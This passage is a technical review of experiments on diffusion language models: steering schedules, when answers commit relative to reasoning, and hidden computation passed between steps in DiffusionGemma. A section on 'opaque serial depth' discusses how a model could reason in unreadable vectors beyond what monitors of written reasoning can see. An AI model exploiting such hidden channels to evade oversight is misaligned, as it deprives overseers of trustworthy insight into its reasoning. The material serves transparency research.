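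In MDLM, the topic features reached half of their total growth by step 22 of 1,024, about 2% of the run. The sentiment features took until step 232, or 23%. The conference abstract of the same work, *Learn and Steer*, gives the 2% figure without saying that it comes from MDLM, so it sounds more general than it is. In LLaDA, sentiment grew first, with about 72% of its growth in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all three attributes grew only in the last quarter.

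These curves are measurements of the network, so they don't show what would happen if someone changed the draft. They also come only from texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the attribute. But the researchers used them to plan a steering intervention, which shifted the chosen features towards the target at each step. One schedule applied the same strength throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, applied full strength in the eighth of the run with the most growth and reduced it elsewhere in proportion to the growth there.

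For topic in MDLM, the adaptive schedule comes close to switching the guidance off after the early steps. The first eighth of the steps contains 71% of the growth in the deepest layer studied, so steering over the remaining steps averages about 6% of full strength. Across the three attributes in MDLM, a classifier's average confidence in the target was 34.2% without steering, 89.1% with the adaptive schedule and 89.5% with constant steering. Perplexity was 46.0 without steering, 59.7 with the adaptive schedule and 86.3 with constant steering. Most of the constant steering seems to have damaged the text without adding control.

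The other models fit this explanation less well. The adaptive schedule lowered the classifier's confidence from 97.7% to 89.1% in SEDD and from 95.0% to 84.8% in LLaDA, though the text was more fluent in both. In Dream, the schedule concentrates guidance in the last quarter of the steps, so there is no early guidance to switch off. Across all four models, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah found that the adaptive schedule gave better quality in 82.2% of cases when control was equal. When quality was equal, it gave more control in only 46.7%.

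This is weaker evidence about drafts than the release experiment, because the researchers chose the best overall strength separately for each schedule and the steering weakened without reaching zero. A cleaner test would steer at a fixed strength for a short, fixed time, either at the peak of growth or well away from it, and then stop completely. If topic settles in the first 2% of an MDLM run, steering it in that window should work far better than steering it with the same strength and duration in the middle of the run.

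### Steering by the order in which words become final

One further method leaves the network's predictions alone. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* changes only which prediction the sampler writes next. At each step, a program puts the network's top guess in every blank, has a classifier score the complete text for the target, then deletes one guessed word at a time and records how far the score falls. It ranks the blanks by

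λ × confidence + (1 − λ) × contribution to the target,

with the contributions rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and writes the guess that comes first. At λ = 1, this is the usual confidence rule. Suppose the target is a negative review, "the" has a confidence of 0.9 and contributes nothing, and "awful" has a confidence of 0.7 and contributes the most. At λ = 0.5, "the" gets 0.45 and "awful" gets 0.85, so the sampler writes "awful" first.

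The texts had 60 positions, and the sampler filled one at each of 60 steps. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 had these effects on the average target score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Model and target | Confidence order | Target-aware order | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, sentiment | 0.35 | 0.63 | not stated |
| Dream, sentiment | 0.30 | 0.71 | 7.0 → 8.0 |
| LLaDA, subjective tone | 0.49 | 0.64 | 8.9 → 12.5 |
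| LLaDA, summary supported by its source | 0.31 | 0.54 | about 22.5 → 26.6 |

Scores from a second, independent sentiment classifier also rose steadily as λ fell, so the sampler hadn't merely exploited quirks of the first classifier. Choosing positions at random changed the score far less and raised perplexity much more.

This is good evidence that drafts influence the text, though the paper doesn't explain why. The sampler always wrote the network's top guess and eventually filled every position. If those guesses depended only on the prompt, each position would get the same word regardless of the order in which positions were filled. The order can matter only because the words already written change the guesses for the remaining blanks.

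The change could happen in two ways. Writing "awful" early may lead the model to choose more negative words around it, or it may only preserve a passing guess that the model would have replaced with "unusual" a few steps later. The average score doesn't distinguish between these. The classifier also influences the order until the last step, so the results don't show when the early words had their effect. Both problems can be solved by using the target-aware order for the first ten steps, returning to the confidence order for the other fifty, and scoring only the words written after the switch.

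## Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A diffusion model's solution to a maths problem usually places the reasoning before the answer, but the sampler can fill in the answer while most of the reasoning is still blank. In a plain masked model, the answer can't change once it is filled in, so any reasoning written later can't have produced it. The finished text may look the same whichever was written first, so experimenters have to record the order in which the words appeared and then alter that order.

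### Correct answers halfway through a run

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, found that LLaDA-8B often has the right answer long before a run ends. They call this early answer convergence. They tested the model on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. At each step they recorded the network's top guess for every position, whether or not the sampler wrote it, and noted when the guesses first matched the correct answer. The first match came within the first half of the steps for up to 97% of GSM8K problems and 99% of MMLU questions.

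These percentages cover only runs whose final text contained the correct answer. They also depend heavily on how the sampler fills the canvas, as the GSM8K results show:

| How the sampler fills the canvas | Right by 25% of the steps | Right by 50% of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident blanks first, in blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
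| Blanks in random order | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The word "Answer:" tripled the share of answers that were right by the halfway point, even though it only marks where the answer belongs and contains no information about the problem. Apparently, the model could often work out the answer before it could determine where to put it.

Leaving out the failed runs inflates the figures for random order. An MMLU answer is a single letter, and in about half of all runs the sampler has written it by the halfway point. The letter doesn't change after that, so the run counts as early convergence if the letter is right and is left out if it is wrong. If early answers are right as often as late ones, this alone would produce early convergence in about half of the remaining runs.

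Most of the useful reasoning may also be finished by the halfway point of a run. LLaDA solved 77.1% of GSM8K problems with a canvas of 256 positions and 71.3% with 128, so most solutions fit in half the space. A sampler that fills blocks from left to right could therefore have written the main calculations after half of its steps.

Even when an answer appears very early, its cause is uncertain. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. About halfway through the run, the draft already gave the answer as 3, but the calculation 2/2 = 1 was still blank, so the model can't have read that result from the canvas. It may have worked out the total from the question, or from the phrase "half that much white fiber", which was already visible in the draft and repeats the question. Testing whether the phrase mattered would require removing it and checking whether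 the model still answered 3.

Li, Zhou and colleagues intervened on the later steps. Their method, Prophet, measures the gap between the scores of the two leading guesses at each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, it fills all the remaining blanks at once with the network's top guesses. On GSM8K, this ended LLaDA's runs after an average of about 160 of 256 steps, with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for full runs. Any reasoning the model would have developed in the remaining steps therefore made little difference to its accuracy. But Prophet keeps everything written before it fills the blanks, so the answers may still have depended on the earlier reasoning.

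### Answers that become final before the reasoning

Yeom and colleagues studied which tokens had become final rather than which ones the network was guessing. They call a run answer-first if the answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. Let t\* be the median step at which the answer's tokens commit and τ the median for the reasoning, both as fractions of the run. The order gap is

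g = t\* − τ,

and a negative g means that the run is answer-first. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, LLaDA-8B with a 512-position canvas had a typical t\* of 0.23 and a typical τ of 0.50. It committed the answer first in 73.9% of runs.

To test whether this order affects accuracy, they restricted where the sampler could write. Under their rule, frontier gating, it can fill blanks only within the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank. It therefore can't write an answer at the end of a long response until nearly everything before it is filled. The network, the prompt and the number of steps stay the same.

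Gating raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy on 1,069 GSM8K questions from 76.9% to 82.5%. When the prompt also included "Let's think step by step", gating raised accuracy from 74.3% to 83.2%. Adding that sentence to the prompt increased the share of runs in which the answer came before the reasoning from 15.9% to 24.5%.

Gating corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers from answer-first runs and only 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This suggests that writing the answer too early caused some of the errors. But Yeom and colleagues point out that they observed which runs were answer-first rather than assigning them, so the errors may have differed in other ways too. Gating also changes the order of the whole text, so it could help by putting the calculations in a sensible order even if the timing of the answer made no difference.

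On MATH-500, gating helped LLaDA-8B more when the model had fewer positions to write in. With 256 positions, it wrote 80% of its reasoning after the answer, and gating added 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, it wrote only 2% afterwards, and gating added 0.4 points. Dream wrote 2% or less of its reasoning after the answer at every length, yet gating still added between 2.4 and 5.3 points. Answering later doesn't always improve accuracy, since changing the window width from 1 to 128 positions also changed when LLaDA-8B's answers appeared but had no clear effect on accuracy.

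### Delaying only the answer

In a further experiment, Yeom and colleagues held back the answer and left the order of the reasoning to the sampler. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The three wrong options were answers to other questions and had the same order of magnitude as the right one. The canvas had a fixed layout of 280 blanks for reasoning, then the words "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter.

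They ran each question three times. In one run, the sampler could fill in the answer letter at any step. In another, it had to leave the letter blank until step 140, about halfway through. In the control run, it had to leave a reasoning token blank until the same step. They chose the reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared closest to the answer letter, usually within one step of it.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over the control |
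|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with additional training on preferences between responses. All three gains are statistically significant, though the one for LLaDA-1.5 only narrowly (p = 0.044). The control changed the sampler's choice of positions at more steps than the answer delay did, so it wasn't a weaker disturbance.

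This is good evidence that the written reasoning can change an answer. The sampler always took the top guess, so the delayed and undelayed runs were identical until the undelayed run wrote its answer letter. When the delayed run filled in its letter later, the network and prompt were the same and only the draft had changed. If it chose a different letter, the words written in the meantime must have changed the prediction.

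The chosen option changed for 7.2% of questions with LLaDA-8B, 8.0% with LLaDA-1.5 and 24.7% with Dream. Most of the changes were improvements. For LLaDA-8B, the delay corrected 4.5% of all answers and introduced errors in 1.2%, and for Dream it corrected 18.0% and introduced errors in 3.6%. If the extra text had only disturbed the choice, we would have no reason to expect so many more corrections than new errors.

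The same numbers also support the view that much of the reasoning is written after the answer is chosen. Without a delay, LLaDA-8B typically wrote its answer letter about 2% of the way through the run, or around step 6, and was right 86.7% of the time. When it had to wait until half of the canvas was full, it gave the same letter on nearly 93% of questions. For most of these questions, the model reached its answer with hardly any written reasoning. Yeom and colleagues warn that such an answer needn't be a guess, because every step runs the full network over the whole question.

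They also give several reasons not to generalise from the result. The reserved blank made the models answer much earlier than they do in ordinary text. The wrong options didn't resemble typical arithmetic mistakes, so a rough estimate might have ruled some of them out. The control token matched the answer's timing but not its influence, and delaying the result of an important calculation might have helped just as much. They couldn't explain why Dream did so badly without a delay. Dream's low starting point left more room for improvement, so its larger gain doesn't mean it answers more prematurely than LLaDA.

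### Why the end of a response fills early

A model may write its answer early because it has already solved the problem, or because it is easy to predict that an answer belongs at the end of the canvas. In *HiLo-RD*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 155 problems that LLaDA-8B answered wrongly with 512 positions and correctly with 1,024. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the failures, because the correct solutions in the 16 pairs of responses they display were only 162 to 355 tokens long.

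They replayed each failed run until the sampler was about to write its first ordinary token in the last tenth of the response. They then delayed writing in that region by blocking it for a tenth of the remaining steps, keeping the canvas at 512 positions. As a control, they made the sampler skip its top-ranked position, wherever it was, at the steps where the delay had changed which position it chose.

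The delay recovered 67 of the 155 correct answers (43.2%), and the control recovered 47 (30.3%). As with Zhou and colleagues' failed runs, many of these could succeed without the targeted change, so only the 12.9-point difference is evidence about the end of the response specifically. The last tenth of the response can also contain more than the answer.

A check on 20 similar problems suggests that the shape of the canvas causes much of the early writing. Just before the sampler wrote near the end, the network gave the token it was about to write an average probability of 46.3%. When Li, Yu and colleagues added 512 visible blanks after the canvas and changed nothing else, the probability fell to 0.25%. It was 46.2% when they added the same number of positions but hid them from the network. The question and the draft were the same in all three cases, so the high probability also depended on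 how close the position was to the end of the canvas.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found that a network's initial confidence is highest near the two ends of the canvas. They attribute the peak at the far end to formatting habits rather than a computed answer. In one problem, the sampler wrote an incorrect total of $1,330 early, but the model gave the correct total of $1,430 when they delayed the answer.

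They then tested the timing of the answer separately from the order within each calculation. Delaying the answer until all the other tokens were in place raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%. Also requiring the numbers in each calculation to appear before its result raised accuracy to 72.0%, so most of the gain came from the order within the reasoning. This suggests that the model used numbers already on the canvas to work out at least some of the results, rather than working out every result directly from the question.

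An early answer might also distort the reasoning that the model writes around it. Li, Yu and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a network gives to other positions when it makes a prediction. Once the sampler had written near the end of the response, attention from unfilled earlier positions to the end was 1.9 percentage points higher at first and 4.2 points higher after 32 more steps.

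To test whether this did any harm, they temporarily stopped those earlier positions from reading the words at the end. Across 20 problems, the block corrected one answer and made another wrong. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea, because the test had little chance of supporting it. The early words stayed on the canvas, so if they included a wrong answer, better reasoning couldn't have changed it. Comparing the reasoning written with and without the block would have been more useful.

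### Masking and corrupting the reasoning

Another approach leaves the timing alone and damages the reasoning. He and colleagues took 2,000 arithmetic problems with correct worked solutions and masked between 4 and 32 digits in the reasoning, along with the whole final answer. The network then predicted the answer in a single pass. None of the solutions stated the answer earlier, so the network couldn't copy it. For each number of masked digits, they tested 16 random mask patterns per problem.

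They expected the answer to suffer most when the network couldn't infer the missing digits. To measure this, they added up the entropy of its predictions for those digits:

E = Σⱼ H(pⱼ), where H(pⱼ) = −Σᵥ pⱼ(v) log pⱼ(v).

E is small when the network can easily fill in what is missing. In the pens example, masking "24" in "4 × 6 = 24" would add almost nothing to E, because the rest of the equation determines it. For each problem, they compared the five patterns with the lowest E and the five with the highest, always with the same number of masked digits.

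| Digits masked | LLaDA: problems compared | LLaDA: wrong answers, low E → high E | Dream: problems compared | Dream: wrong answers, low E → high E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 22.5% → 51.0% | 128 | 15.8% → 33.1% |
| 8 | 81 | 14.6% → 38.8% | 322 | 9.3% → 27.2% |
| 16 | 182 | 12.7% → 37.6% | 762 | 9.4% → 27.7% |
| 32 | 813 | 10.5% → 39.0% | 1,513 | 21.1% → 51.0% |

Errors were 17.3 to 29.9 points more common when the network was less certain of the missing digits. The question was visible every time, so the network also used the numbers in the reasoning when they were there.

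He and colleagues compared only problems in which some patterns led to a right answer and others to a wrong one, and the columns for the number of problems count these. With four digits masked, LLaDA had only 40 such problems out of 2,000. For the rest, it didn't matter which four digits were missing. With 32 masked, it had 813. A model can therefore depend heavily on its reasoning as a whole even if it hardly depends on any few digits in it.

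The high-entropy patterns may have shared other features, though. He and colleagues didn't match patterns by distance from the answer, so the high-entropy ones may have hidden more numbers in the final equation, which matter most. The solutions were also complete and correct before masking, whereas the reasoning in a model's own run may contain mistakes or come too late to be useful.

Researchers have run a harsher test on DiffusionGemma, which starts from random tokens rather than masks. They put random tokens into a share of the reasoning positions, put the same random tokens back at every step so that the sampler couldn't repair them, and counted how often the answer changed. They also held the model's own reasoning fixed in the same way, to separate the effect of the random tokens from the effect of fixing the text.

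The random tokens changed the answer more often on problems that language-model judges had rated as harder, and the answers to those problems also took longer to settle in ordinary runs. The model usually became confident of the answer before settling the reasoning on problems where the random tokens seldom changed the answer, but usually settled the reasoning first where they often did. This is what one would expect if the model computes easy answers directly and works through hard ones in writing.

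Uncertainty could also explain part of this pattern. A model is less certain of its answers to hard problems, and uncertain answers may change after almost any disturbance and would tend to settle late. Tests with random tokens can't distinguish the two explanations because, unlike the targeted edit in the pens example, random tokens don't favor any particular new answer. DiffusionGemma also passes probabilities from step to step, so putting random tokens on the canvas may not remove all traces of the reasoning.

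### Answers printed before the reasoning

When a prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, an autoregressive model has to give its answer before writing any reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that masked diffusion models often settle the reasoning first, even when the answer comes first in the text. Simple reasoning tokens reached high confidence and settled early, while harder answer tokens settled later. According to the paper, this helps the models stay accurate when the prompt asks for the answer first.

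This seems to conflict with the answer-first runs, in which an answer at the end of the page became final before the reasoning. But both results show that the order of words on the page does not reliably indicate the order in which they became final. *Thinking Out of Order* varied the order requested in the prompt, while Yeom and colleagues kept the layout fixed and varied which positions the sampler could fill.

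*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* includes a case where the answer changed as the model filled in its reasoning. The model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first. At step 3, its guesses were split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and its leading two-digit guess was 12. At step 4, it settled on 9. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots of the endpoints and changed the answer to 8, with much higher confidence.

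There are nine squares from 20² = 400 to 28² = 784 if 400 counts and eight if it doesn't, so the 9 may not have been an arithmetic mistake. The model may have changed it because the reasoning made clear how to treat the lower endpoint.

The sequence fits the idea that the reasoning corrected the answer, but it's only an observation. The three extra steps also gave the network three more passes over the question, which could have improved both the reasoning and the answer. To separate these effects, an experimenter could save the draft at step 4, hold random tokens in the reasoning positions for the next three steps, and see whether 9 still becomes 8. In some runs, a wrong answer stayed in place. The researchers suggest that the model may be able to correct itself only if it remains uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has settled.

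### Difficulty, model and format

Testing a model without written reasoning gives a rough idea of how often it needs that reasoning. Yeom and colleagues told LLaDA-8B to reply with only the answer, and it solved 45.7% of 247 GSM8K questions. When the prompt allowed reasoning, it solved 77.7%, and frontier gating raised this to 84.6%. For nearly half of the questions, then, any written reasoning may only explain an answer the model can reach without it. But writing more than the answer raised the success rate by at least 32 points, which is hard to explain if the reasoning is always an afterthought. Part of the gain could come from the extra passes through the network before the answer rather than from the content of the text.

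Written reasoning is probably more necessary on harder problems, as the test on DiffusionGemma suggests and as Jia and Mu found for autoregressive models. Yet the model committed its answer before its reasoning more often on these problems. On GSM8K, the share of such answer-first runs rose from 4.5% for the problems with the fewest solution steps to 41.1% for those with the most. On MATH-500, it rose from 36.4% at the easiest level to 92.2% at the hardest.

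Dream's answers appeared to depend more on its reasoning than LLaDA's did in one experiment and less in another, so no simple ranking of the models holds across tasks. In the delay experiment, Dream's answers changed far more often than LLaDA's when more reasoning was on the canvas. In Liao and Li's questions with short written answers, the old reasoning kept LLaDA from using new evidence but had little effect on Dream.

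The answer format affects when a model commits its answer as much as the choice of model does. In ordinary responses to MATH-500 problems, Dream typically committed its answer 42% of the way through the run. With a blank reserved for a single letter, it committed its answer 0.7% of the way through. For LLaDA-8B, the figures were 23% and 2%. The tasks also differed, so the reserved blank may not explain the whole change.

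Computer code has almost no distinction between reasoning and answer, because the body of a function is itself the answer. Frontier gating had no measurable effect on the two sets of coding problems that Yeom and colleagues tried. Prophet also saved little time on code, because the model remained uncertain for longer. It made LLaDA only 1.2 times as fast on HumanEval, compared with 3.4 times for Dream on Sudoku puzzles.

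None of these experiments puts a wrong number into the reasoning and checks whether the answer follows it. An experimenter could do this by combining the delay with an edit. In a multiple-choice version of the pens problem, they could keep the answer letter blank until step 140, change "24" to "26" just before then, and see whether the model chose 21 instead of 19. Testing whether the answer influences the reasoning requires a separate experiment, in which the experimenter replaces an early answer letter with another option and checks whether the reasoning written afterwards arrives at the new number. Both effects could occur in one run, because the sampler may write some of the reasoning before the answer and the rest after it.

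## Intervening on the probabilities carried between steps

In a plain masked model, any guess the sampler doesn't write to the canvas is lost before the next step. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, passes its guesses on as vectors, so a word that never appears on the canvas could still affect the finished text. An experimenter can test this by changing the vectors and leaving the visible words alone.

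### How DiffusionGemma refines a canvas

DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and writes 256 tokens at a time. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), its sampler starts with a random token in every position, drawn from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and a vector of zeros for each position. Each step then works like this:

1. The network reads the prompt, the canvas and the vectors, and gives a probability for every token at every position.
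2. The sampler sharpens these probabilities, which favours the likelier tokens, and draws one token for each position.
3. It keeps the drawn tokens where the network is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. It turns each position's probabilities into a vector for the next step.

The vector is a weighted average of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. If pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and E(v) is its embedding, the average is

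sᵢ = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) × E(v).

A small extra network processes this average, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the visible token at that position.

The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, from most to least certain, and keeps a token as long as the entropies ranked before it add up to no more than 0.1. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.3 and 1.2, it keeps the first four tokens, because the entropies before the fourth add up to 0.09 and those before the fifth add up to 0.39. If even the most certain position has an entropy above 0.1, the sampler keeps only that position's token and the other 255 are noise. Nearly everything the network computed in that step then reaches the next one through the vectors.

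A run takes at most 48 steps. It stops sooner if the average entropy is no higher than 0.005 and the top guesses haven't changed since the previous step, which happens after about 12 steps on average. The network's last top guesses become the finished text, which the model freezes before starting on the next 256 tokens.

This sampler redraws every token at each step instead of copying visible words, so a word stays only if the network predicts it again with enough certainty. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which tokens the sampler kept in 600 texts. In 4,524 cases, it kept a token at one step and later reopened the position. This happened at least once in 380 texts, though half of the 600 texts had at most two cases.

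When DiffusionGemma reopens a position, the vector may still put most of its weight on the old word. This complicates the edits described in earlier sections. If an experimenter changes "24" to "26" on the canvas but leaves the vector alone, the network receives conflicting inputs. If "24" then returns, the model may have recomputed it from "4 boxes of 6 pens" or recovered it from the vector.

### How much hidden computation the vectors allow

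The vectors matter to people who monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning, because a model could do some of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* measures how much of this reasoning a model could do using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that never passes through a state people can read.

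The researchers used a program to calculate upper bounds on this depth for DiffusionGemma and for Gemma 4, the autoregressive model that Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

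Gemma 4 writes a readable token after every pass through the network, so its longest hidden chain covers one pass. If DiffusionGemma's vectors are unreadable, its longest hidden chain covers all 48 passes. A typical run has only 12 to 16 steps, which would lower the ratio to between 7 and 10.

These figures describe what the design permits rather than what the model does. The fall from 28.6 to 1.1 depends entirely on whether the states count as readable, since DiffusionGemma itself does not change. The researchers tested whether the states are readable by removing most of the information in the vectors.

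### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

They tried two rules for deciding which tokens to keep in each vector. One keeps the k most probable tokens, and the other keeps every token above a cutoff p. (They call the second rule "top p", a name that usually refers to something else, but Engels, McDougall and colleagues confirm in a discussion of the work that it is a simple probability cutoff.)

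Neither rule deletes the remaining probability. The program spreads it evenly over all the discarded tokens, so that the kept tokens have the same probabilities as before. If r is the probability left over, the new average is

Σ p(v) × E(v) over the kept tokens + r × (average embedding of the discarded tokens).

Because the vocabulary is so large, the average embedding of the discarded tokens is nearly the same at every position. The last term can therefore tell the next step how uncertain the network was, but not which of the discarded tokens were more probable. A cutoff of 0.03 leaves at most 33 tokens at a position. If no token reaches 0.03, that position passes on no specific guess.

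The researchers applied the cuts at every position and every step, then tested the model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only those with probabilities above 0.03, was enough to match the unaltered model's performance. DiffusionGemma therefore doesn't seem to need the long tail of unlikely tokens for these tasks. But the tail could still matter on a few problems even though the averages match, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* lists the search for such problems as an open question.

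The researchers next examined whether people could make sense of the surviving tokens. They ran the model for the full 48 steps on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They counted a surviving token as interpretable if it matched the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away. They also counted a token if it was similar in meaning to one of those final tokens, which they defined as being among that token's 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding matrix.

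With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of the surviving tokens met this standard even in the first steps. The top-eight rule left many more unexplained tokens, especially late in the run, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues add that the unexplained early tokens may still make sense, for example as guesses for a different wording.

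Matches at nearby positions are common partly because the model can predict that a word will appear before it can predict where. When it wrote a function to classify sequences of brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at a cluster of positions before the word's position was fixed. The researchers call this token smearing.

The standard is generous, though, because up to about 1,070 different tokens could match at a single position, counting neighbours in meaning. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, but common words such as "the" would often match by chance. Comparing the surviving tokens with the finished text of an unrelated prompt would show how often this happens. A true match shows that the guess predicted the final word, but the guess may not have influenced it, because both could come from the prompt.

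### When harsher cuts fail

Performance fell when the researchers kept fewer tokens, which suggests that the model needs at least some of its alternatives. The researchers who put random tokens into DiffusionGemma's reasoning repeated the truncation and found a different explanation. With harsh cuts, the model often repeated one token over and over and never reached an answer. They prevented most of these loops by changing the sampler:

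| Setting | Standard | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, from first step to last | 0.8 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Entropy limit for keeping tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With the gentler settings, the model performed well even when each vector kept only its most probable token.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* supports this explanation because it describes the same fault occurring without truncation. Before the last stage of training, the model often fell into repetitive loops when it had only 48 steps. The repeated token also made the network very certain, which triggered the stopping rule too early. The released model still loops occasionally. Truncation may therefore have caused the same looping, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the model lost information it needed to solve the problems.

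The second and third choices may still help the model to write quickly, even if slower runs at the gentler settings can do without them. The sampler draws all the tokens in a step independently, and the technical report presents the carried vectors as one way to reduce the resulting conflicts. A sampler that keeps fewer tokens at a time creates fewer conflicts and gives the network more chances to pass information through the visible canvas.

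This result also doesn't show that the model can do without the vectors. A vector with a single leading token still carries a guess at positions where the canvas shows only noise, so the model loses its alternatives but keeps a complete hidden draft. Testing whether it needs that draft would require removing the leading guesses too, for example by setting all the vectors to zero at each step.

### Adding probability to a second-choice letter

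The same researchers then looked for tasks in which a token other than the leading guess affects the result. They asked DiffusionGemma to choose a letter from A to W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually answered "G, J".

They saved the state partway through a run and raised the probability of a letter other than G at the first position, always keeping G the most likely. Anyone reading only the top guesses would have seen no change. In the example they show in full, they raised the probability of H. One step later, the most likely second letter had changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

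They repeated this with other letters and averaged the results over random draws. Each injection mostly raised the probability of the letter three places after the injected one, while the probability of J fell. This is good evidence that the network used the injected letter, since merely damaging the state would not be expected to favour the matching letters.

The example covers a single step, so it doesn't show whether the finished text would have read "G, K", "H, K" or "G, J" again.

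In a further test, they injected several letters at once and counted a trial as a success only if the target of every injected letter rose by more than the average for the other possible targets. If each target has an even chance of beating the average, random responses to three injected letters would succeed about one time in eight. The actual success rate was higher than chance.

The model therefore seems to be able to shift several letters in the same step, but this may take less machinery than it sounds. Suppose the network represents the alphabet as points on a circle. Moving three places is then a rotation, and a rotation is a linear operation, so applying it to a blend gives the blend of the separate results:

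shift(0.6 × G + 0.4 × H) = 0.6 × J + 0.4 × K.

The network can apply one rotation to the whole blend without treating G and H separately, which the researchers propose as a natural explanation.

It also fits their negative results. They found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three or take an absolute value. Neither is a linear operation on a circle, so applying it to a blend doesn't generally give the blend of the right answers. But the model might also be bad at these tasks, or need more than one step for them. Making the injected letter the leading guess would help check this. If the answer still didn't change to match, the test would provide little evidence about whether the network can use its second choices.

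### Removing a rival sentence

Injecting a letter shows what the network can do with a second choice, but not whether the model relies on second choices in ordinary runs. To look for a case where it does, the researchers asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in reverse order.

For the first few steps, the leading guesses read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." The model then switched to "All for one and one for all." Only the second sentence is a palindrome, so the switch corrected a mistake. The second sentence's probability was close to zero at the start and grew gradually until it exceeded that of the first.

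The researchers then ran the model again and removed the probability of the second sentence's words from a certain step onwards. This time the model stayed with the sentence about leaves instead of switching. The minority guess therefore seems to have helped produce the final text before it became the leading guess.

How much this shows depends on what the removal covered. If it changed only the carried vectors, the network could still have predicted the second sentence from the prompt and the canvas, and the result would mean the network depended on the earlier guess. If the removal also kept the words off the canvas, the second sentence could hardly have become the final text, whether or not the network depended on that guess. Removing the same amount of probability from unrelated words would be a helpful control.

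The example also comes from a deliberate search for this behaviour, so it shows that a minority guess can matter, but not how often it does. The researchers describe such cases as rare.

### The digit that becomes "Gold"

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes what may be a more striking case, in which a token affects the text and then disappears. The model was prompted to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term depends on the terms before it, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position.

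In some runs the model first guessed the digit 3, filled in the later terms, and changed the 3 to "Gold" once those terms had stopped changing. The paper calls the digit "causally necessary" for the later terms. But the researchers inferred this from how the leading guesses changed, and they don't report any run in which they altered or removed the digit.

Their account is plausible, because the model has to get the number from somewhere to calculate the next one. But it could have calculated the later terms inside the network, with the visible guess of 3 as a by-product. "Gold" also doesn't hide the number, because the prompt includes the rule that it replaces a 3. A model could therefore read "1Gold" as 13 and continue the sequence.

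An intervention could show whether the later terms depend on the temporary digit. Take the Fibonacci sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. While the model is still guessing 13, the experimenter changes the 3 to a 4, both on the canvas and in the vector, and holds it there for a few steps. If the model calculates from that digit, the next two terms should become 22 and 36, since 8 + 14 = 22 and 14 + 22 = 36. After the experimenter releases the digit, the model might still replace it with "Gold". The finished text would then contain the two wrong numbers but not the 14 that caused them.

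To test whether the digit is necessary, the experimenter would have to remove it rather than change it. Putting "Gold" there early would not be enough, because of the rule in the prompt. The experimenter would have to replace both the token on the canvas and the vector with uninformative ones. The model might still recover the number from the earlier terms. If the later terms came out right, the digit would not have been necessary, even if changing it to a 4 would have altered them.

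### Why early guesses can lock in

The replacement doesn't always work. Sometimes "Gold" is the model's second or third guess but never becomes the first. The researchers suspect lock-in, in which an early confident prediction stays even though the sampler allows it to change. They suggest that lock-in may also explain some of the wrong answers that remain after the model finishes reasoning.

A feedback loop between the network and its own output could cause lock-in. When the network assigns a word a high probability, the sampler usually keeps it. At the next step, the network receives both that word on the canvas and a vector pointing to the same word, so it may assign the word an even higher probability.

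Sharpening could strengthen this loop slightly. The sampler sharpens probabilities by raising the odds between two words to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. At the starting temperature of 0.8, a word three times as likely as its only rival rises from 75% to 80%. A typical run stops after 12 steps of a 48-step schedule, when the temperature is about 0.7 and the same word would rise from 75% to 83%. It would rise to 94% at the schedule's final temperature of 0.4.

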